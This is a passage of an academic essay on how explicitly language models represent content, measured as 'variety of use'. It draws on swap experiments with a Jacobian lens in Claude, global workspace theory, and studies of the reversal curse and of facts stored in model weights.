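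Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. These include work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, by Engels and colleagues on features with more than one dimension, and by Kantamneni and Tegmark on language models that use trigonometry to add.

Linear readers can handle some of these cases. Suppose a network placed the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle in two dimensions. No single direction would put them in order from Monday to Sunday. But a weighted sum could pick out any one day, because each point lies further out in its own direction than the others do. It couldn't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because the two groups are interleaved around the circle. It would therefore be misleading to call the encoding of the day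 simply linear or nonlinear, since a linear reader could easily extract some facts about the day but not others.

Attention is a different kind of exception. To decide how much one position should draw on another, an attention block multiplies a linear function of one position's state by a linear function of the other's. The natural probe for a relation between two words is therefore bilinear, meaning linear in each state separately. Hewitt and Liang used such a probe for grammatical dependencies. It scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 per cent on the control, and was less accurate but more selective than the probe with a hidden layer.

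Even the best-chosen set of probes shows only what the next block could read, whether or not it does. Researchers have found readable content in Claude that plays no part in some of the tasks it is relevant to.

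## Variety of use: testing one internal state across many tasks

A probe can detect from a model's internal state that a passage is in Spanish. It is equally accurate whether the model uses that state for many tasks, one or none. To find out what the model uses the state for, an analyst has to change the state and see how the model's behavior changes on several tasks.

Swaps therefore give us a way to measure Clark's second dimension, the number of kinds of use that a system can make of a content. Let $T$ be a stated set of tasks whose answers depend on the content, and let $a_t(x)$ be the right answer to task $t$ when the content is $x$. The analyst swaps $x$ for $x'$ in the same way for every task and records the model's new answer, $o_t$. The variety of use is the share of tasks in which the answer changes as the new content predicts:

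$$V_T = \frac{\#\{t \in T : o_t = a_t(x')\}}{\#T}.$$

A task belongs in $T$ only if the model gets it right before the swap and the two contents predict different answers. Swapping France for Germany is no test on a question about continents, since the answer is Europe either way. After the swap, the model must also give the specific answer that the new content predicts. Scrambling a state can spoil an answer for many reasons, but it is very unlikely to change the capital the model names from Paris to Beijing.

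An earlier section defined variety as the number of tasks that a content can serve within a limit on processing. In a swap, the network sets that limit, because the layers after the swap must finish the task with their existing weights. The test therefore counts the tasks that the content serves in the network as it is now. This count may be too low, because if the network carries the same content in two states and needs only one of them, swapping either one alone will not change the output.

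### The Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that Ana is happy, and who knows what it is to be tired, must also be able to think that Ana is tired. He called this the Generality Constraint and limited it to combinations that make sense. He reasoned that every thought about Ana draws on the same ability to think of her. Without that shared ability, the thought that Ana is happy would have no structure and no part in common with the thought that Ana is tired.

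Correct answers don't show that a network has anything like this shared part. A model that knows the capital, language, continent and currency of France might have one state for France that four later processes use, or four separate states that each help with one question, and its answers would be the same either way. If swapping one state changes all four answers together, that is evidence for a common element. Variety of use therefore tests the structure Evans cared about more directly than behaviour does.

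Evans required every sensible combination, whereas variety of use is the share of tasks in which a state can be used. A share of nine tenths needn't violate his constraint, because he was describing an ability, and people can have an ability without succeeding every time they use it. But if the same task failed every time, the content would lack one of the combinations he required.

### Contents that only one process reads

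Steiner objected that this kind of measure underestimates how explicit representations in specialized modules can be. The visual system, for example, compares the images from the two eyes to estimate how far away things are. Even if only the processes that produce depth perception use the result, it could still be a distinct state with a definite content, ready for immediate use. It seems odd to call that state implicit just because no other process can access it.

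We can resolve this by specifying whose tasks we are counting. For the depth module, $T$ contains only the module's own tasks, and the share may be 1. For the whole person, $T$ also includes describing the comparison, remembering it and reasoning from it, and the share is close to 0. The content is therefore explicit for the module and much less so for the person. These claims are compatible, just as a binary numeral can be easy for a programmer to read and hard for a child.

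A drawback of this reply is that any content a one-task module uses gets the maximum variety score for that module, so those contents can be compared only by ease of use. Steiner's objection still succeeds against anyone who calls a content explicit or implicit without saying for what.

### The Jacobian lens

Tests of this kind are central to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find internal states that a model could put into words, the researchers measured how activations in the middle of the network affect the words it produces later.

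Suppose we slightly change one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Later layers compute from the changed value, so the stream at the last layer changes too. A table called a Jacobian matrix records how much each number at the end changes for a small change in each number at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

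Here $t$ is the position of the token where the change is made, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one, so the average includes effects on what the model may write immediately and later. Any single text mixes general effects with local ones. For example, in a text that asks for a capital city, strengthening "Spanish" might make "Madrid" more likely. Averaging over many unrelated texts should mostly remove such local effects, leaving the general tendency to mention Spanish.

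To read a state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final step, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $W_U$ computes the scores, "norm" rescales its input, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading of the state. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the stream that belongs to one token, so tokens such as "Spanish" and "French" each have their own vector.

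There are more lens vectors than numbers in the stream, so combinations of them can describate almost any state. However, only about 25 are usually active at once. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of states that a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The J-space part of the state accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in activations at any point in the text.

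### How the swap works

A swap exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in a state. If $V$ is a matrix whose columns are the vectors for the old and new words, the researchers compute

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $c$ holds the two amounts, $V^{\dagger}$ is the operation that finds them, $\sigma$ exchanges them, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the swap, normally 1.

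Suppose the stream has three numbers, the vector for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state (3.6, 0.8, 5) is then 3 parts Spanish, 1 part French and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two amounts gives 1 part Spanish, 3 parts French and the same remainder, or (2.8, 2.4, 5). At double strength the change is twice as large, so the amounts become −1 for Spanish and 5 for French. A double-strength swap can produce states unlike any that the model normally enters, so its successes are somewhat weaker evidence about normal use.

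The previous section described swaps in which a flexible map performed the computation in place of the network. That is much harder here, because the swap changes the state along only two directions, which the researchers computed from ordinary text without fitting anything to the task. They did choose the band of layers and the strength of the swap.

A lens vector could still contain the answer as well as the content. In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The swap may have worked because the vector for "ant" includes a little of "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves at different depths. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, by a median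 of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer from the animal.

An arithmetic example supports the same conclusion. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) the likely answer, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) likely. The researchers inserted the same number both times, so the difference must come from how the later layers used it.

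On 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", swapping that step for a random alternative produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Sixteen functions

The most direct test of variety used countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, Gurnee and colleagues wrote four prompts about different facts, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of" for countries. The researchers applied the same swap to all four prompts, at every token in a band of middle layers. Four countries allow twelve possible swaps, which gives 48 trials across the four prompts. The other three categories had the same number, for 192 trials in all.

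| Category | Swaps that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

At double strength, the total rose to 101. Results were better for months than for animals. In most of the failures, the model still gave the right answer for the original word, and the predicted answer was often lower on its list of likely outputs.

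The total of 76 is an average over sixteen words and four unrelated sets of questions, so it doesn't measure the variety of any single state. It also hides the most informative result, the difference between countries and numbers. The six failures for countries can affect at most six of the twelve swaps, so at least half of the swaps changed the answers to all four questions. Those swaps had a variety of 1 for this set of tasks, though four questions about well-known facts make a small set.

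*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, treats the overall figures as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not as evidence of perfect control over the answer. That seems fair for the average, but it is a little too cautious for countries alone and too generous for number words.

The joint change shows that the four processes read a common format, but not that they read a single state in one place. Anthropic concludes that all the questions draw on one shared representation, since editing one of several question-specific copies would have left the other answers unchanged. This is right if the copies were in different formats. But the researchers made the swap at every token position in several layers, and each prompt asked only one question. Claude could have produced a new copy for each question, all along the same direction, and the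 swap would have changed every copy. A common format is still enough for the kind of structure Evans had in mind, since his constraint concerns a shared ability rather than a location.

### The Spanish passage

In the next experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a short passage and one of several different kinds of task that depend on the passage's language, which the text never names. They then swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another.

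| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

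For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the answers to the first four questions followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the results on the last two tasks hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. So a probe would have found the content in every task, but the model's use of that state varied between tasks.

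The last task is weaker evidence than the others because it is unclear what answer the swap predicts. A model that represents the surrounding text as French might answer "no", because the inserted sentence would match. But most of the sentences would still be in Spanish, so the passage would contain two languages and "yes" would be correct. By the definition above, the task may not belong in the set.

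The continuation task doesn't have that problem, because a French continuation would plainly differ from a Spanish one. Its weakness is that the researchers made the swap at the question's tokens and not at the passage's, so the model could have continued in Spanish by reading the same kind of state from the passage. But the passage's tokens were equally available when the model named the language, and it still gave the swapped answer. The model therefore uses different information for the two tasks, or reads it from different places.

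We can describe the state's variety as about a half or two thirds, depending on whether the three questions about authors, greetings and currencies count as one task or three. We discuss how to count tasks in a later section. The choice of count doesn't affect the finding that reports and inferences depend on this state in a way that continuing the text does not.

### The length of a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters it has written to know where the next line should start. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages and gave the model three tasks: continuing the text with the line breaks in the right places, stating the line's length, and giving the first letter of that number when spelled out.

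For one passage, the model gave the length as 46 and the first letter as F. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties. The answers changed to 65 and S, but the line break stayed where it was. The lens showed no number words while the model continued the text. It showed them at twenty positions when the model had to state the length, and at more when it had to find the first letter, although the model never wrote a number in that task.

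The lens showed no numbers while the model continued the text, so there was probably very little to swap, and the swap's failure to move the line break adds little to the lens result. But the model still broke its lines at about the right width, so it must carry the length in some other state that the lens can't read.

This is very close to Steiner's insulated module. The line's length is available to whatever process places line breaks, and for that process it may be as explicit as anything in the network. When a question requires it, the length also appears in the J-space, where other processes can use it. The same content therefore has at least two vehicles, which differ in variety of use. Asking how explicit the length is in Claude is misleading unless we say which vehicle we mean.

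The two kinds of vehicle can even conflict. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was in Python. The lens reading for "python" rose sharply. They also used a probe for the programming language, from which they had removed everything in the J-space. Its output hardly moved in response to the instruction, but moved a great deal for real Python code. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capital letters, instructions of this kind shifted the probe's output by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples shifted it by three to six. The model had "Python" in the J-space while the rest of its activations still matched JavaScript. Perhaps the J-space state meant something closer to "imagine Python" than "this is Python", but we can't tell which from the word the lens prints.

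### Inside and outside the J-space

Other directions might work as well as lens vectors. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method to find directions for the unspoken intermediate steps in 90 prompts. To get a direction for China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China without naming it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each direction into the part that a few lens vectors can reproduce and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

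| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | – | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The part outside | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their pre-swap values. Without that restriction, the outside part could change the answer indirectly, because later layers could read it and write the new concept into the J-space. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent suggests that most of the outside part's effect was indirect.

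The results for reports were similar. When the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside the J-space did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the J-space was held fixed.

This is good evidence that the J-space is the main route to the answer in these tasks, even though it holds a small part of the relevant activity. But all of these tasks require reports or inferences. To show that the activity outside the J-space has its own uses, we would want the reverse result, where swapping the outside part of "Spanish" makes the model continue the passage in French while it still names the language as Spanish. Together with the original experiment, this would show that one content has two vehicles, each used for different tasks.

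### Removing the contents altogether

A more drastic test removes many contents at once. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors and set the state's component along each to zero, across bands of layers of varying width. They excluded the vectors for words the model was about to write, to avoid blocking the answer directly.

On ordinary text, the model usually still predicted the same next word, which makes it less likely that it continued the Spanish passage by reading "Spanish" from the J-space at the passage's own tokens. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell nearly to zero when the band was widest. It still did about as well as before on some of the fourteen types of task, including multiple-choice questions, finding an answer in a given text, and judging sentiment or grammar. Its scores on analogies, summaries, translation,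 simple ciphers and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because the text then held intermediate results that otherwise had to stay in the J-space.

The researchers describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible. They count simple factual recall as automatic, yet scores on a set of trivia questions fell sharply. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will be automatic or flexible, and they suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, "automatic tasks don't need the J-space" is true by definition, so it can't be a discovery. The list of which tasks failed and which didn't is still informative, whatever the two groups are called.

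We also can't measure a particular content's variety of use by removing everything. A sonnet may fail because the model has lost its planned rhyme, its subject or its concept of a sonnet. Swaps are better because they change one content, so we can predict a specific result.

### Connections in the weights

If many processes use the J-space, we would expect the model's weights to connect to it widely. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to each direction, on a scale where the typical response to a random direction is 1. The response to lens vectors rose to about 10 in the middle layers, while the response to the directions in which individual neurons write their output stayed near 1. They also matched each neuron's input weights with the most similar direction in a pool that was half lens vectors and half neuron directions. In the middle layers, 60 to 65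 per cent of neurons most closely matched a lens vector, compared with about 15 per cent earlier in the network.

Some of this follows from how the lens is built. A lens vector measures how a change at layer $\ell$ affects the output, and part of that effect passes through the next MLP block. This mixes some of the block's input weights into the vector, so we should expect the block to respond to it more than to a random direction. The researchers found a similar pattern with directions from a sparse autoencoder, which learns them from activations alone. That weakens this explanation, but they still used the lens to sort those directions. The lens's construction is also a harder way to explain the match with the output weights of earlier neurons, because the lens is calculated only from later layers.

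A further experiment gives better evidence that some of the connections matter. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads (the separate units within attention blocks) that copy J-space contents most faithfully from one token to another. This changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off random heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept inserted into its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads caused no such drop. These connections clearly matter for reports, but only the swaps show how many processes use a content that could reach them.

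### Why some swaps fail

The lens has one vector per token, so it works only for concepts named by a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried making a vector for a longer word by averaging the activations just before the model would write it, then correcting for what other words have in common. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not. A concept that fails the test may therefore still be represented by a state that has a high variety of use but that the lens can't pick out.

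This could explain the number words, none of which swapped successfully at normal strength. Failures were most common where the original word was only weakly present in the lens, and number words were the weakest. Either the model works with small numbers outside the J-space, in which case the variety of use really is low for J-space states, or it has a widely used state for each number that doesn't line up with the vector for the number's name, in which case we have only failed to measure the variety.

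Other experiments in the paper suggest that the answer varies by case. Swapping line lengths changed both the stated length and its first letter, so number vectors can work. In the arithmetic example, swaps worked for the results 21 and 42 but had almost no effect on the 4 and the 17 in the first sum. The model may store its calculated results in the J-space but add the numbers it was given elsewhere. An analyst could repeat the 48 number-word swaps using a direction for each number built by averaging activations, as the researchers did for other intermediates. If the swaps then worked, that would show the lens was at fault.

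It also matters that Anthropic developed the model, the method and the tests. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, but they can use Anthropic's released code to run the lens on models whose weights are public. *J-Space* tried it on Google's Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and came top in layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws". An older method, which applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers, showed "spider" only after layer 26. This example shows that the lens can read an unspoken concept in another company's model, but we would also need the swaps to learn how many tasks use that concept.

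### A workspace and a matter of degree

The paper takes its main idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists largely of specialized processes working separately, and that a content becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the version of this theory they helped develop. They regard the finding as a landmark in consciousness research and think the J-space meets their first criterion for a conscious machine, that selected information becomes available for flexible use throughout the system. They see only preliminary signs of their second criterion, that the system monitors itself.

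They also list important differences. In their theory, special neurons with long connections make up the brain's workspace, but the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. Loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer has no loops within a single pass. These differences matter when comparing the model with the brain, but much less for variety of use, which depends only on which tasks a state affects.

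Dehaene and Naccache think entry into the workspace should be all-or-nothing. This seems to conflict with a graded notion of explicitness. In response to Dehaene and Naccache's first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that replaced the name of a country with a blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other.

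That result concerns which content the state carries, not how many tasks use that content. "Spanish" was in the J-space for every task with the passage, but it affected only some of the answers. Even if a content is always either in or out of the workspace, its variety of use can still be a matter of degree.

A model can also use the same content differently in different layers. The commentators suggested a test in which people have to avoid an obvious answer, and the researchers adapted it for Claude. A sentence about croissants and the Louvre implies France, and the model has to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the later layers, the model became less likely to say it under both instructions. When they removed it from the earlier layers, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Across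 63 such items, the model needed the earlier state to avoid a word but not to say it, a difference that testing the two layers together would have hidden.

The commentary is informed but not independent. Its authors exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team and suggested several of the experiments they praise, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help write the first draft. They also proposed trace conditioning, a test in which a person or animal has to link two stimuli separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic then suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

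All these experiments change activations. When a swap replaces France with China and the model answers "Beijing", the answer also depends on the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. That fact is stored in the weights, and the swap doesn't change it.

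## Stored knowledge that serves some tasks and not others

Researchers usually test the facts stored in a model's weights through behaviour. They train a model on a fact, or choose one that was probably in its training data, and ask several questions that depend on it. The share of questions the model answers correctly measures the stored content's variety of use. Reporting this measure separately from the variety of an active state avoids merging the two, as Steiner accused the process view of doing. But correct answers alone don't show whether all the questions depend on one entry in the weights or each depends on a separate entry.

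### Facts learned in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on facts about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". One set of 30 facts put the description before the name, and another put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. The researchers then gave the model one half of each fact and asked for the other.

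| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a model that had learned a fact with the name first was given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the set. Larger models didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence in its prompt, so the same content can be used to answer both questions when it is in the prompt but only one when it is in the weights.

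GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem with real people. Given a list of 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent for 79 per cent of them. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents' names instead, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

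Variety clearly fell short in the fine-tuning experiment, since each fact served one question out of two. Ease depends on the reader, as we can see from the earlier four-weight network. It turns the pattern for Madrid, (1, 1), into the pattern for Spain, (4, 2), but it has no operation that goes from Spain to Madrid. An analyst who can read the weights can go backwards by inverting them:

$$W^{-1}=\frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

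The analyst could also run both capitals through the network and see which one gives Spain. The same search is possible with a language model. If $n$ is a name and $d$ a description, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(n\mid d)=\frac{P(n)\,P(d\mid n)}{\sum_{n'}P(n')\,P(d\mid n')}.$$

A model that has learned name-first facts supplies $P(d\mid n)$, so an analyst with the list of 30 names could treat them as equally likely, try each one, and choose the name that makes the description most probable. GPT-3 reproduced half the descriptions exactly, so this search should find many of the right names. The analyst would need 30 runs of the model to recover a reversed fact that the model can't recover when asked directly.

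*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified model. Training only on forward facts leaves zeros in the block of weights that a reversed question would need, so the right answer gets no advantage over the others. The failure also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy on one reversal task of about 80 per cent for GLM and 0 per cent for Llama, which has a different training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the failure by also training models on reversed text with names left intact. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

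A model that answers both a question and its reversal may still have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the reversal failure and found little evidence of a single representation that works in both directions. The linear probes and distances between representations were more consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. Models answered a reversed question only if training had at some point required them to predict its answer. If the fact is stored twice, the training gives the content more uses without giving any single representation more uses.

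*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", so some reversals aren't fair tests. Someone who learns that Ana is a doctor shouldn't answer "Ana" whenever asked to name a doctor, so that question doesn't belong in the set of tasks used to measure variety.

### Reciting a fact and using it

A stored fact can also be useless for answering questions in the forward direction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half, who had appeared in the training biographies but not in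 the fine-tuning questions.

A model trained on one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6 per cent correctly. A larger model, trained for 1,350 passes over the single biographies, still failed. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training raised the score to 86.6 per cent, even with single biographies.

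Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find out why. In the single-biography model, the probe identified the employer only about 2 per cent of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model seemed to have learned something like "whoever was born on this date, in this city, and studied this subject at this university works for Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply enough of that description. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probe read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the person's name.

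The single-biography fact had low variety, since it helped the model to continue the biography but not to answer questions. But the probes suggest that we had also misidentified its content, which may have been "Whoever fits this description works for Meta" rather than "Anya works for Meta". Both predict the same next word in Anya's biography, but only the second is enough to answer a question about Anya.

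In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li removed this problem by starting with models that could already extract birth dates and subjects almost perfectly. They trained these models to answer questions that required one further step, either immediately or after writing out the relevant facts. The subjects had an arbitrary ranking from 0 to 99. These are the results after training on questions about 50,000 people:

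| Question about people not used in training | Baseline | Answering immediately | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than he was? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does her subject rank higher than his? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The model had difficulty sorting months into odd and even. Although there are only twelve months, training on 10,000 people gave just 75.9 per cent accuracy, which improved with more training. For the subjects, even 2.5 million training examples barely raised accuracy above chance. Practice at writing out the facts didn't help when the model then had to answer without writing them out. The model could therefore retrieve a stored subject, but could use it for ranking only after writing it down.

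One possible explanation is that a transformer finishes retrieving "Communications" only in its last few layers, which leaves few layers to look up the subject's rank and compare it with another. When the model writes the word out, the word becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can use it. The probe results in Part 3.1 fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the probes read the last hidden layer. Content that is readable there may have arrived too late to be used for anything except choosing the next word.

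Allen-Zhu and Li describe the weakness as inherent to language models. That seems too strong if it covers all silent steps, since researchers changed the number of legs in Claude's answer by replacing its unspoken "spider" with another animal. But looking up a second fact differs from comparing two facts about arbitrary people, and GPT-4 did have trouble with such comparisons. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked it which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was born first, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time without written steps.

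They also tested whether a model could identify a person from a list of attributes. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six, unless the training biographies had put some attributes before the name. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could give the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse in a series of forward steps, by writing the current verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number.

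### The gap in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each question $q$ they collected eight answers and calculated $g(q)$, the share of the gradable ones that were correct. They then defined two terms for a fact $f$:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q\in E_f \text{ with } g(q)>0.5, \qquad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for all } q\in Q_f.$$

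The set $E_f$ contains two prompts that begin with the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. The set $Q_f$ contains four questions without that text, two in each direction. A fact is encoded if the model correctly completes at least one of the prompts, and known if it correctly answers all four questions. These labels are useful for finding failures, but they hide differences of degree, since a model that answers three of the four questions correctly gets the same label as one that answers none.

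GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without written reasoning, they fell short of the standard for knowledge on about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they fell short on 11 or 12 per cent. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference, but the popularity of the fact did. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and could directly recall 84.6 per cent of those it encoded. For the least visited pages, it encoded 94.5 per cent and could directly recall 63.3 per cent of those.

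The reversal failure was much smaller than in 2023. GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. We can't conclude that GPT-5 can reverse facts it has learned in only one order, because many facts appear on the web in both orders. To test whether it can, researchers would have to teach a recent model invented facts, as Berglund and colleagues did.

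On multiple-choice questions, nine of the models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the two-way association and only have trouble recalling it. But a one-way association could also produce this result. If the options for "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" include Oasis, a model can start from "Oasis" and retrieve "the Boardwalk", which is the direction it learned. Written reasoning might narrow the gap in a similar way, by producing candidates for the model to check.

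### Answers that a model favours but does not give

Recognition without recall also appears in studies of models' internals. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) compared the knowledge shown by a model's internal scores for possible answers with the knowledge expressed in its outputs. The paper calls the difference hidden knowledge and reports finding it consistently, though to varying degrees. In the most extreme case, the model knew an answer perfectly by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

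This affects variety, because the content helps to judge a proposed answer but not to produce one. It also affects ease, which we can measure here by the number of attempts needed. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that $m$ independent attempts all miss it is $(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is one in ten thousand, a thousand attempts will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. So an answer can be practically unreachable by sampling even when its probability isn't zero.

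Like the truth probes discussed earlier, the internal score could be responding to something other than knowledge of the fact that usually goes with correct answers, such as how familiar the answer is or how well it fits the question. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the model may be able to recall the fact in the right context. Knowledge that seems available only inside the model would then appear in its answers with a better prompt.

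### Orbits without forces

The failures so far concern single facts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about a general theory. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets and tested it with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained model a little data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should lean towards Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

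$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant.

The transformer predicted orbits very accurately but showed no such leaning. When the researchers had it predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, the formula they found made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the same failure in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and says the cause is unclear.

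The missing force could be calculated in a few steps from the planet's mass and the orbit the transformer predicted. Suppose the planet's position along one axis is 10, 9 and 6 at three times, one unit apart. Its velocity is first −1 and then −3, so its acceleration is −2, and multiplying by its mass gives the force along that axis. The network didn't learn to predict the force from the small amount of data on the new task, so both ease and variety fell short if we take "force" as the content.

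The network may not have represented force at all. The laws that Johannes Kepler published before Newton describe planetary orbits as ellipses without referring to forces, and a network that learned to continue ellipses wouldn't need to represent them either. In that case, the network would have good access to a different content rather than poor access to Newtonian mechanics. Or it may represent the physics in terms that the tests missed, as happened with the "black" and "white" labels in Othello. The inductive bias probe still measures something useful, since models that did better on it also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on new tasks that depended on the same mechanics.

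### Knowledge within a budget

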